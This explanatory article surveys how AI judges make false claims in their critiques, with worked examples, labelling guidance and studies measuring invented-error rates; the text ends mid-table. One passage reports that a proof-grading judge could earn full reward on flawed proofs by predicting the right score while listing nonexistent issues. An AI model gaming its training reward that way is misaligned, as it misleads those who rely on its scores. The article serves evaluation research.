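# False claims in the critiques of AI judges: how they arise, how to detect them and what they do to benchmarks

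## What a judge's critique contains and when a claim in it is false

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system. People began using LLM judges around 2023, when chatbots were giving long, open-ended answers that no simple program could mark. Older automatic metrics mostly measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether an essay or a proof is good, and human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. LLM judges are now used well beyond chatbots. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found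 134 studies that used one on clinical tasks, and they warn that such judges may hallucinate.

A judge usually returns a verdict on the response (the output it is grading) and a critique of it. The verdict is a score, a label such as "correct", or a preference between two candidates. The critique describes in writing what is right or wrong in the response. Zheng and colleagues counted these explanations among the method's main attractions because they make the scores interpretable. However, the explanations can be false, and they make the scores interpretable only if they are true.

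### How a judge works

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs. In words:

(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(type of evaluation, criteria, item, reference)

The judge produces a result, called the verdict, and a critique, which consists of an explanation and feedback (suggestions for improvement). The item it evaluates is the response. The criteria often take the form of a rubric, a list of things the judge must check. A reference, an answer or expert solution that serves as the standard, is optional. In practice, all of these inputs go into one prompt as plain text, along with the task that the response was meant to carry out. The judge also draws on its parametric knowledge, the information it stored during training, and nothing in a critique reliably marks which statements came from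 the prompt and which came from memory.

In the simplest set-up, the judge scores one response. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version for mathematical proofs. Its judge lists the issues it finds, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

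A judge can also compare two responses and pick the better one. This tends to reveal small differences that would not show up in separate scores, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. It also adds a new source of error in the critique, because the judge may confuse which response contains what.

Where a question has a fixed answer, the judge may only need to compare the response with a reference answer. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions, the judge extracts the final answer from the response, explains whether it differs meaningfully from the reference, and answers yes or no. The prompt forbids it to solve the problem or to argue for any other answer. Adding a reference can also help a lot in the other set-ups. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with the two candidate answers in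 both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments under the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

A judge sometimes gives its verdict before its critique, so the critique can't be how it reached that verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares this order with the reverse and finds that putting the critique second made it agree better with the verdict in seven of eight settings. This order also made the judge more useful for training other models. But a critique can fit the verdict perfectly and still be false.

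### Why people want the critique

A developer can't tell what to fix from a score of 4 out of 10 alone. For debugging, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends prompts that require a short justification for each criterion, so that someone can audit the scores later.

Critiques also serve as feedback for revision. In the runs that used the most compute, Shao and colleagues paired each promising proof with several critiques, favouring those that reported problems, and had the model write a new proof from each pair. They repeated this for up to 16 rounds. A false claim in a critique may lead the model to change a step that was already correct.

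Training is a third use. Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof-writing model with the judge's score. They noticed that, because of how they had trained the judge, it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score while listing issues that did not exist. To fix this, they added meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test suite for advanced proofs, has a similar check, which includes whether the text of the proof supports the claimed error.

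Teams also use critiques for error analysis. A team has a judge grade a few thousand responses, sorts the complaints in the critiques by type, and decides that the model's main weakness is, say, arithmetic. This use is probably the most exposed to false claims, because the claims themselves are the data. Even if the judge's verdicts are excellent, false claims in its critiques could lead the team to fix the wrong problem.

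### What makes a claim false

A claim is the smallest statement in a critique that can be true or false by itself. "The response gets the speed wrong and ignores the units" contains two claims. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits critiques into such claims and separates observations about a response from assessments of it. For example, "the response gives the travel time as five minutes" is an observation, and "five minutes is wrong" is an assessment. The paper's checking prompt requires an observation to match the response and an assessment to survive an independent check, since a response can claim to be correct and still be wrong. Splitting a critique requires care with hedges, because "probably wrong" and "wrong" are different claims.

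Whether a claim is false depends on the source it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues propose stating in advance what counts as the source of truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then classed as true, false or unknown, and a text contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

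For a judge's critique there are four things a claim can be false about:

- The response. The critique misquotes it, or reports a missing step that is there.
- The reference. The critique attributes to the expert solution a value or a method that it does not contain.
- The task, including any rubric. The critique faults a response for exceeding a word limit that nobody set.
- The outside world. The critique "corrects" a date that was already right.

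A claim in a critique is hallucinated if it contradicts the response, the reference, the task or facts about the outside world, or if it has no basis in any of them. The first three are finished texts, so a supposed quotation from the response is false if it doesn't appear there. But failing to find support for a claim about the outside world doesn't show that it is false, and Liu and colleagues mark a claim that nobody can check as unknown. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, makes a related distinction between output that is inconsistent with the input and output that the input can neither support nor refute.

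When the reference is itself wrong, the claim "the answer differs from the reference" can be true while "the answer is wrong" is false. Under the rules of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the reference counts as correct anyway. Someone auditing critiques in medicine might well want the opposite rule, and should write it down before labelling anything.

Hallucinated claims include false praise, but the most damaging kind is usually the invented error, where the judge reports a mistake that the response does not contain.

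### What a false claim is not

A missed error is a real mistake in the response that the critique does not report. A critique can miss the decisive mistake even when all its claims are true, so claim precision, the share of a critique's claims that are true, does not measure missed errors.

A harsh remark can still be true. If a response has no sources, the remark "The response cites no sources" is true, even if it is unkind and beside the point. The critique makes a hallucinated claim only if it adds that the task required sources when it did not.

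Finally, a judge can reach a wrong verdict by giving true claims the wrong weight. An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that a score that detects one of these failures can miss others. They damaged 2,000 judgments in controlled ways and checked which of three automatic scores fell. The score for the truth of claims detected 90.5% of the cases in which they had replaced real evidence with invented details, 30.4% of those in which they had deleted key points, and 1.0% of those in which they had only flipped the verdict. A separate score, for whether the verdict follows from the reasons, detected 95.5% of the flipped verdicts.

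Omissions were the hardest to catch, and even the score designed to detect them found only 64.1%. To notice one, a checker needs its own list of what should be there. The model that wrote those lists for Sun and colleagues recovered only about 29% of the issues in a human-annotated set.

### Verdicts and reasons

The verdict and the reasons can therefore be right or wrong independently, which gives four combinations. One comparison from Sun and colleagues can illustrate all four. The question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answers about 6.62 hours. Response B makes a unit conversion error and answers about five minutes. The top row below paraphrases two critiques that a model produced, and the bottom row is made up.

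| | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict (A is better) | B converts the speed of light incorrectly and so gets a far smaller result, five minutes. | B's five minutes is factually correct, but A keeps to the standard simplification. |
| Wrong verdict (B is better) | B uses a more exact value for the speed of light. | A's arithmetic is wrong, and the journey takes five minutes. |

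*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict with unsound reasons. The top right cell is one case of this, but the term also covers critiques whose claims are true. In the paper's example, a judge correctly prefers the more empathetic of two replies but gives its bullet points as the reason. The reply does have bullet points, so the claim is true, even though it is a bad reason for the verdict.

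A judge's wrong verdict is hard to spot by reading its critique, because the critique seldom points to the right one. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, annotators tried to work out the verdict from critiques in English, Norwegian and Urdu. Where the judge had been wrong, they recovered its wrong verdict from 87% of the critiques and the right one from only 2%. These figures don't show how many of those critiques contained false claims and how many were just selective. Finding that out requires checking the claims one at a time.

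### A worked example

The following case is made up. The question asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and why it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The reference reads: "100 °C. Air pressure is lower on a mountain." The response reads: "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a mountain the air pressure is lower, so water boils at a lower temperature. At the summit of Everest, 7,849 metres up, it boils at about 70 °C." The judge has to mark the response correct if it agrees with the reference on both parts, and incorrect otherwise. It returns "incorrect", with a critique of five claims:

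| Claim in the critique | What it is about | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The sea-level figure matches the reference. | The reference | True |
| 2. The response states that air pressure rises with height. | The response | False: it states the opposite |
| 3. The response never mentions vapour pressure. | The response | True, if harsh |
| 4. The question also asked for the temperature in kelvin. | The task | False: it did not |
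| 5. Water does boil at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest. | The outside world | True |

Claim precision is three out of five, or 60%. Claim 2 is an invented error, which anyone who rereads the response will catch. Claim 4 is harder to catch because the response does lack a figure in kelvin, and only rereading the question shows that the complaint is unfounded. Without those two claims, the only remaining complaint is about vapour pressure, which neither the question nor the reference requires, so the verdict should have been "correct".

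The response does contain one mistake. It gives Everest's height as 7,849 metres instead of 8,849. The critique doesn't mention this, so checking its five claims would not reveal the mistake.

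## The kinds of false claim and how to recognise each

The boiling-water critique made two kinds of false claim. It misstated the response, and it invented a requirement. Researchers have documented both kinds in real judges, along with a third, in which the judge misreports something buried in a long record of an AI agent's work. Critiques can also misstate the reference answer, or say that the judge checked a source when it didn't, and those errors need separate tests.

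### Invented facts about the response

The clearest early cases come from puzzles, because a short program can check every claim about them. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 solve puzzles and judge solutions to them. One puzzle was graph colouring. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The solver must colour every vertex, using a limited number of colours, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. You can check a solution by comparing the colours at the two ends of each edge. GPT-4 received the edges and a colouring, and had to name any joined vertices that shared a colour.

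In one of the paper's examples, the graph has 17 edges, and the colouring breaks the rule on three of them: 9–11, 10–13 and 11–13. GPT-4's critique correctly reported 9–11 but missed the other two. It also reported one false violation, claiming that vertices 0 and 3 share an edge and both have colour 1. Both vertices do have colour 1, but no edge joins them.

Across the 500 colourings in the test, GPT-4 usually picked two vertices that did share a colour and invented an edge between them. Less often, it took a real edge and misstated the colours at its ends. It never invented a vertex. Such claims look plausible on a quick read because the vertices exist and half of each claim is true. Detecting them requires checking both whether an edge joins the two vertices and whether they share a colour. A few false claims could be recognised from the critique alone. For example, one critique listed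 different colours for two vertices and then objected that the colours were the same.

Invented edges were most common in correct colourings, which have no errors to find. Stechly and colleagues counted 72 cases with an invented edge among the 100 correct colourings and 26 among the 100 random ones. They attribute the difference to guessing, since a guess often hits a real error in a colouring full of them, while any error guessed in a correct colouring is invented.

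They found similar trouble with plans. In Blocksworld, a toy planning problem, a hand moves blocks between stacks, and each action has preconditions, such as the hand being empty before it picks up a block. GPT-4 correctly rejected 70 of 100 plans that contained an impossible action. It correctly named the action and the preconditions that failed in only 8 of the 100, and it often misstated whether a precondition held. Checking only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

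In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1,000 correct expressions, GPT-4 correctly evaluated 81.6% of them as 24 but marked only 79.1% as correct. So it miscalculated nearly a fifth and rejected some that it had just evaluated correctly.

Stechly and colleagues then had GPT-4 propose a solution and judge it. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, it tried again using its own critique, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4's critiques with those of a program that is always right. The last column comes from a separate test of GPT-4 as a judge.

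| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4's critiques | Solved with the program's critiques | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15.5% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97.1% |

Self-critique made GPT-4's results worse in three of the four tasks. Most of the damage seems to have come from GPT-4 rejecting correct solutions, and the false details in its critiques were probably not the main reason. When the program's feedback was only "wrong", GPT-4 did about as well as with a full explanation, except in ordinary Blocksworld.

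An earlier study from the same group, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), seems to show the opposite. GPT-4 rejected only 1 of 55 valid Blocksworld plans and passed 38 of 45 invalid ones. But the study tested it on the final plan from each self-critique loop, and a loop ended as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan. GPT-4 had therefore already accepted most of the plans in the sample, which makes it look more lenient than it was.

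The judge makes these errors partly because it answers without doing the check. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step first reduced the share of correct Game of 24 expressions it rejected from 20.7% to 4.3%, and raised the share of puzzles the self-critique loop solved from 3% to 32%. Graph colouring improved much less. GPT-4 still rejected 60.2% of correct colourings, and the loop solved none of the problems.

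GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current judge would invent an edge. Newer models still reject good work, however. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took an existing judge of web-browsing agents and replaced its model, GPT-4o, with the much newer GPT-5.2. The share of failed tasks that the judge passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful tasks that it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. Some of these wrong rejections may have rested on true but trivial complaints rather than invented facts.

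### Misreported content of a long record

An agent that operates a phone or edits code leaves a record of many steps, and the evidence that matters may be anywhere in it. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 records of agents using phone apps and had people label each one a success or a failure. They found 48 records that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong when the judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 78 when the judges ran on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

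Wang and colleagues sorted these wrong verdicts by cause but did not label individual sentences in the critiques. Each cause still suggests a false claim to look for. The last column gives invented examples of these claims that fit the paper's cases.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | GPT-5-mini | Qwen | A claim to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly rejected** | | | |
| The judge relied on the last screenshot | 12 | 1 | "The agent never created the folder." |
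| The judge was stricter than the benchmark | 9 | 4 | "The task requires a sent message." |
| The change left no visible trace | 7 | 1 | "The agent did not add the songs to the queue." |
| No screen confirmed the change | 2 | 1 | "The account is still public." |
| **Wrongly passed** | | | |
| The judge overlooked a condition | 5 | 27 | "The agent found the nearest car park." |
| The agent did only part of the task | 5 | 27 | "The agent saved the note." |
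| A screen merely looked right | 8 | 17 | "The screen shows the requested result." |

Most of GPT-5-mini's errors were successes it rejected, while most of Qwen's were failures it passed. Someone auditing a judge like Qwen should therefore spend more time checking its praise than its complaints.

In the folder case, the agent created the folder and then moved to another screen, where the record ends. A typical sign of this mistake is a sweeping negative, such as "never" or "at no point", based only on the end of the record. Wang and colleagues have some direct evidence of the cause. They built a simple judge, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model, when it received 48 screenshots instead of only the last.

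Claims that something is missing need particular care. In the song case, the agent added the songs from a menu but never opened the queue. A judge can correctly say that no screenshot shows the songs in the queue, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent did not add them. Rosset and colleagues have a useful rule for similar claims by agents, which also works for judges. They accept "there is no online booking" if none of the pages shows a booking option and nobody would expect one to exist. They count it as an error if the agent had not looked at everything it needed to.

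Longer records seem to make all this harder. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether a response met a single criterion from a rubric. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on criteria that the response met and its accuracy on criteria that the response did not meet. The best score was 94.7% on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 89.4% on records of coding agents, which averaged 49,400 tokens.

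The coding records were also messier, with failed attempts and repairs, so length may not explain the whole gap. A second experiment gives clearer evidence because it changed only the number of criteria the judge checked in each call. When the judge checked four or five at once, all six models did worse on coding records, often by more than ten points. For long records, it is safer to ask about one criterion at a time.

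### Invented requirements

Rosset and colleagues use the term "phantom criteria" for requirements that a model writes into a rubric although the task neither states nor needs them. In one case, the user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The model-written rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent scored 5 points out of 9 and failed. With an improved rubric that left out the three extra requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

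This kind of false claim is easy to miss because the critique can be accurate about both the response and the rubric. It may be true that the response gives no Spotify links and that the rubric requires them, but false that the user wanted them. The auditor therefore has to check the rubric against the task if a model wrote it, but should treat the rubric as the standard if the people running the evaluation wrote it.

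One cause of phantom criteria was letting a single model call write the rubric and score the agent. The model then tended to shape the criteria around what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues have the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the record of the agent's work, and forbid it to grade on anything the user did not ask for. They estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of their verifier's gain in agreement with people. They don't report how common phantom criteria were, or how much this fix alone helped.

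Judges also add requirements to rubrics that people wrote. Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of leading models and found that the two main types were this "requirement expansion" and accepting partial evidence as full compliance. In one case, a response described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, and the human annotators judged that it met the criterion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 marked it as unmet because the response did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure. On coding records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 often treated steps as compulsory when they were optional or when their conditions had never arisen. A common sign of requirement expansion is the phrase "does not explicitly state" where the criterion asks only for the substance.

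An invented rule can also make a judge too lenient. In another case from Peng and colleagues, the rubric required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but the agent wrote in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, passed it because English matched the language of the user's request, which is a sensible norm but not the one in the rubric. The critique contained no complaints, so checking complaints would not reveal this mistake.

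These habits differ between models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had fairly similar scores, but any two shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If a few badly written criteria had caused most of the errors, the overlap should have been much larger.

Simple fixes have had mixed results. Peng and colleagues told judges to accept equivalent wording, which ought to stop complaints like the one about GitHub, but on coding records the instruction made five of six models less accurate overall. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority usually helped a little, but it can't remove an error the judge makes consistently. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and on those criteria extra votes made the wrong answer more likely.

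### False claims and stricter standards

Some complaints are hard to label because the judge and the annotator disagree about how good a response must be. It helps to check a complaint's description of the response separately from the requirement it applies. A complaint is false if it describes the response wrongly, or if it attributes to the task or the rubric a demand that isn't there. If the description is right and the written standard can reasonably be read either way, the complaint reflects a difference of standard. Such complaints should have their own label, because counting them as false would overstate how often the judge makes false claims.

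**Nitpicks.** Suppose an agent reports a price of $5.95 as $6. "The response rounds the price" is true. "The price is wrong" is true if the user asked for the exact price, but false if they only wanted a rough figure. Rosset and colleagues found that an early version of their verifier failed many agents over details this minor. One later fix was to have the verifier judge whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, and to give it a list of issues that always count as minor. This corrected more than ten wrongful rejections. The fix helps the verifier decide how much a remark should matter, but not whether the remark is true.

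**Gaps in a proof.** A proof might use, without naming the theorem, the fact that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. If a judge writes "The proof does not name the theorem", that is true. "This step needs a justification" is a difference of standard, since a first-year marker might insist on one while most experts would not. "This step does not follow" is an invented error. A reader can check whether a gap is harmless by trying to fill it. If a line or two of standard argument is enough, the claim that the proof breaks down there is false. If the gap skips the hard part of the problem, the complaint is true.

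**Graders stricter than the rubric.** Peng and colleagues told their human annotators to accept a paraphrase unless the rubric demanded a particular term, value or format, and not to add requirements. But annotators had to mark a criterion as unmet if the response left out a number, comparison or qualifier that the criterion required. Under these rules, the complaint about the GitHub filter is false.

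One case in the phone study is less clear. The task was "Start chatting in message", and the judges rejected an agent that had opened a new conversation but sent nothing. The benchmark counted opening the conversation as success. Both readings of the task are reasonable, so this is a difference of standard unless the judges had been told the benchmark's definition. Some disagreement will remain even with good rules. Two groups of annotators working for Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of labels, even after about 6% of the criteria were removed as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

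**Clinical inference.** *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Augnito, used a model to write medical notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations. One judge had instructions to flag every claim that the conversation did not state directly, and it flagged 35.2% of claims on average. Human reviewers flagged 10.4%. A second judge, which had instructions to accept reasonable medical inferences and could consult medical reference material, flagged 9.1%.

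In one example, a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen and takes antacids, and the note says "likely" peptic ulcer disease. A judge can truthfully say that the patient never mentioned an ulcer, but the claim that nothing in the conversation suggests one is false. A specific drug dose that nobody mentioned is a fabrication under either set of instructions.

The strict judge followed its prompt, so a difference in standards explains much of the gap between 35.2% and 10.4%. The second judge's average is close to the human average, but it may not have flagged the same claims. The study also changed the instructions and added the reference material at the same time, so its results don't show which of them helped. The wording of the prompt matters well beyond this study, because nearly all the studies in Li and colleagues' review of healthcare judges relied on prompt engineering.

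### A short labelling guide

1. Read the task, the rubric and the response before the critique, and write down the errors you find. Critiques are persuasive. When Rosset and colleagues showed reviewers their verifier's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. The paper credits the verifier with spotting failures that the reviewers had missed, but a well-written false critique could sway people too.
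2. Split the critique into claims, and keep every "probably" and "may".
3. If a claim describes the response, find the passage. If it says that something is missing, search the whole response, including the middle.
4. If a claim says that something was required, copy out the words that require it. Use the task for this if a model wrote the rubric. If there are no such words and the task doesn't need the thing either, label the claim false. If the words could reasonably mean either thing, label it "different standard".
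5. If a claim says that something is wrong, work out the answer yourself or run a test, without relying on the judge's argument. Label the claim "unknown" if you can't settle it.
6. For each false claim, note whether it misstates the response, the reference, the task or the outside world, and whether it is a complaint or praise. A pile of invented requirements calls for a better rubric or prompt, while misreported records may call for fewer questions per call.
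7. Have a second person label the same claims without seeing your labels. Settle disagreements by going back to the text, and add any new ruling to the guide.

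## Measuring how often a judge invents errors

Developers have known since at least 2023 that LLM judges invent errors. *INSTRUCTSCORE* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model to list the mistakes in a text, with a location and an explanation for each. The paper reports that the model sometimes listed "errors" that were not errors and gave locations that did not exist in the text. In one case, the model marked down a translation for containing "whole family loves reading", but that phrase was in the reference, and the translation had "family love reading".

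In *TIGERScore*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a similar judge and had experts review 459 errors it reported. The experts faulted 164 of them, or 36%, for hallucination or illogical reasoning. In a separate check, GPT-4 passed 89% of the judge's reports. The two figures give very different impressions of the judge, but they are not directly comparable, because the experts marked single errors and GPT-4 marked whole reports on different samples.

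A rate of invented errors means little unless you know who labelled the claims and what they counted. The two main ways to measure the rate are to have experts label the claims in a judge's real critiques, or to give the judge some responses with planted errors and some known to be correct. Labelling gives the rate in real use but takes a lot of expert time. Tests with planted errors take much less work to mark, but their results depend on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

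### Labelling the claims in real critiques

Expert labelling works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the judge's real critiques, including critiques of responses that it passed.
2. Have at least two experts apply the labelling guide above. For each critique, this produces a list of the response's real mistakes and a label for every claim.
3. Compute claim precision from the labels.
4. Divide the number of real mistakes that the critique reports by the number on the experts' list. This gives recall.

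Precision is best reported as a range when the truth of some claims is unknown. If 80 of 100 claims are true, 10 are false and 10 are unknown, precision is between 80% and 90%.

Claim precision can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, because many claims only restate what the response contains, and these are usually true. A critique with nine accurate restatements and one invented error has a claim precision of 90%, even though the only error it reports does not exist. The share of reported errors that are invented is therefore worth computing as well.

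Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, were early to turn this procedure into formulas. Their method, MetaCritique, compares a critique with a reference critique, which is meant to be accurate and complete:

precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

recall = claims in the reference critique that the critique also makes / all claims in the reference critique

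F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a critique makes eight claims, six of them true, and covers four of the ten claims in the reference critique. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 score is 0.52. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a judge can't get a high score by making one safe claim or by listing every possible complaint.

MetaCritique used GPT-4 to write the reference answers and reference critiques, split the critiques into claims and label the claims. To test GPT-4's labels, postgraduate students labelled the claims in 300 critiques, 100 written by people and 200 by models. GPT-4 matched the students' labels on 88% to 89% of the claims it checked for truth, and on 85% to 87% of those it checked for coverage. Another student, who labelled a sample of 100 claims, matched the labels about as often.

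When most of a judge's claims are true, even a fairly accurate labeller can overestimate how many are false. Suppose 95% of the claims are true, and the labeller is right 88% of the time on true and false claims alike. It will mark about 84% of the claims as true, and most of the claims it marks as false will actually be true.

The labelling model may also misread a passage in the same way as the judge, in which case the check misses the invented error. The students' labels don't fully rule this out, since the students worked from GPT-4's reference answers. Recall has a similar problem, because a critique gets no credit for finding a real mistake that GPT-4's reference critique missed.

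An example from philosophy shows how a model can accept a plausible false claim. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques, each rated for correctness and other qualities. One of the arguments tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all her beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what someone believes, and three experts rated the critique's correctness at 0, 0 and 0.2 out of 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 1.0. This was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, so it doesn't show how often the model accepts false claims.

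### What experts have found in peer reviews

Some of the best-labelled data comes from scientific peer review. Like a judge's critique, a review lists weaknesses in a text, and a reader can check them against that text. But papers are longer and harder than most responses, so the rates of invented errors may not carry over to judges that grade simpler material, such as short answers.

Human reviewers also make many false claims. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, had 15 graduate students check human-written reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2023. In these reviews, 15.2% of the weaknesses were "misinformed", meaning that they were incorrect or rested on a false premise about the paper, and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed, meaning that the paper already answered them.

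The students had trouble with weaknesses that mixed true and false premises or relied on an unstated false one. Ryu and colleagues therefore had a model write out all the premises of each argument. For example, a reviewer might write, "The method is too slow for phones because it needs a second per image." The stated premise is that the method needs a second per image, and the unstated one is that any method this slow is too slow for phones. If the paper reports a tenth of a second, the stated premise is false, whether or not the unstated one is true.

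The model reconstructs the reviewer's argument in a loop that runs up to ten times. It drafts the premises and the conclusion and translates them into logical formulas. A program called a SAT solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and if it doesn't, the model tries again. Once the conclusion follows, the model translates the formulas back into plain language and checks that they still represent the reviewer's argument. The solver checks only the logic, so the students still had to judge whether each premise was true. They rated 1,748 premises from 422 arguments.

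A weakness is misinformed if even one premise in its argument is false, so the rate per weakness can be several times as high as the rate per premise for the same reviews. The arguments had about four premises each. If each premise independently had a 4% chance of being false, about 15% of the arguments would contain at least one false premise.

Ryu and colleagues also tested whether models could do the labelling. The eight models they tried, including GPT-5, reached F1 scores of only about 0.4 to 0.5 at finding misinformed points. Splitting arguments into premises raised GPT-5's score on arguments from 0.22 to 0.48. The task is hard for people as well. The students' median agreement across groups was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

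*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of AI and human critics. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers. The others came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could search the web and open each paper's supplementary files and code. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper.

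A criticism counted as correct only if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The "incorrect" criticisms therefore include some that described a real problem unclearly, so the rates below are upper limits on how often reviewers invented errors.

| Reviewer | Correct | Incorrect or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 13.8% |
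| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 20.9% |

All three models made incorrect criticisms significantly more often than the top-rated human. They made them less often than the lowest-rated human, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The scientists who rated the criticisms also picked the best and worst reviewer of each paper, which makes the gap between the two human figures wider than it would be between two typical reviewers. The midpoint of those figures, about 86%, is a crude estimate for the average human. By that estimate, GPT-5.2 is level with the average human and the other two models are slightly below.

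The models' correct criticisms were more often important than the top-rated human's correct criticisms. Kim and colleagues found that 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the top-rated human's.

Of the scientists' 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 37 described a model reporting something as missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air pollution did not correct for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Fifty-four comments described criticisms that ignored the norms of the field, and many of those criticisms were true but too severe.

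Even these expert labels are uncertain. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first on correctness 85.8% of the time. Since both called most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They disagreed on roughly 14% of the criticisms, which is about as many as the models got wrong. The average rates are still useful, but a single "incorrect" label is not strong evidence that a criticism is false.

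A third study gives much lower rates. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) mainly tried to detect AI-written reviews, and also tested whether false claims could help identify them. They took reviews of 30 ICLR papers, removed claims too vague to check, and had Gemini 3.0 Flash look for hallucinations in the rest. It found 0.32 per human review and fewer per AI review, from 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B.

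Human reviews in their ICLR 2021 data contained about 23 claims on average, and AI reviews about 32. The model therefore flagged roughly one human claim in 70, and at most about one AI claim in 190. These rates are far below the 14% to 18% in the scientists' study, but the two studies counted different things. Duarte and colleagues told the model to flag only clear false statements about the paper, such as an invented dataset, and to pass anything that could be a misunderstanding. They also counted claims that only summarise the paper. Their manual checks suggest that the model's labels were mostly right under this narrow definition, but the sample was small.

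The rates so far look like this side by side:

| Whose critiques | Who labelled them | What counted as false | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned judge from 2023 | Experts | A reported error with hallucinated or illogical reasoning | 36% of reported errors |
| ICLR reviewers, 2021–2023 | Graduate students | A weakness that is wrong or has a false premise | 15.2% of weaknesses |
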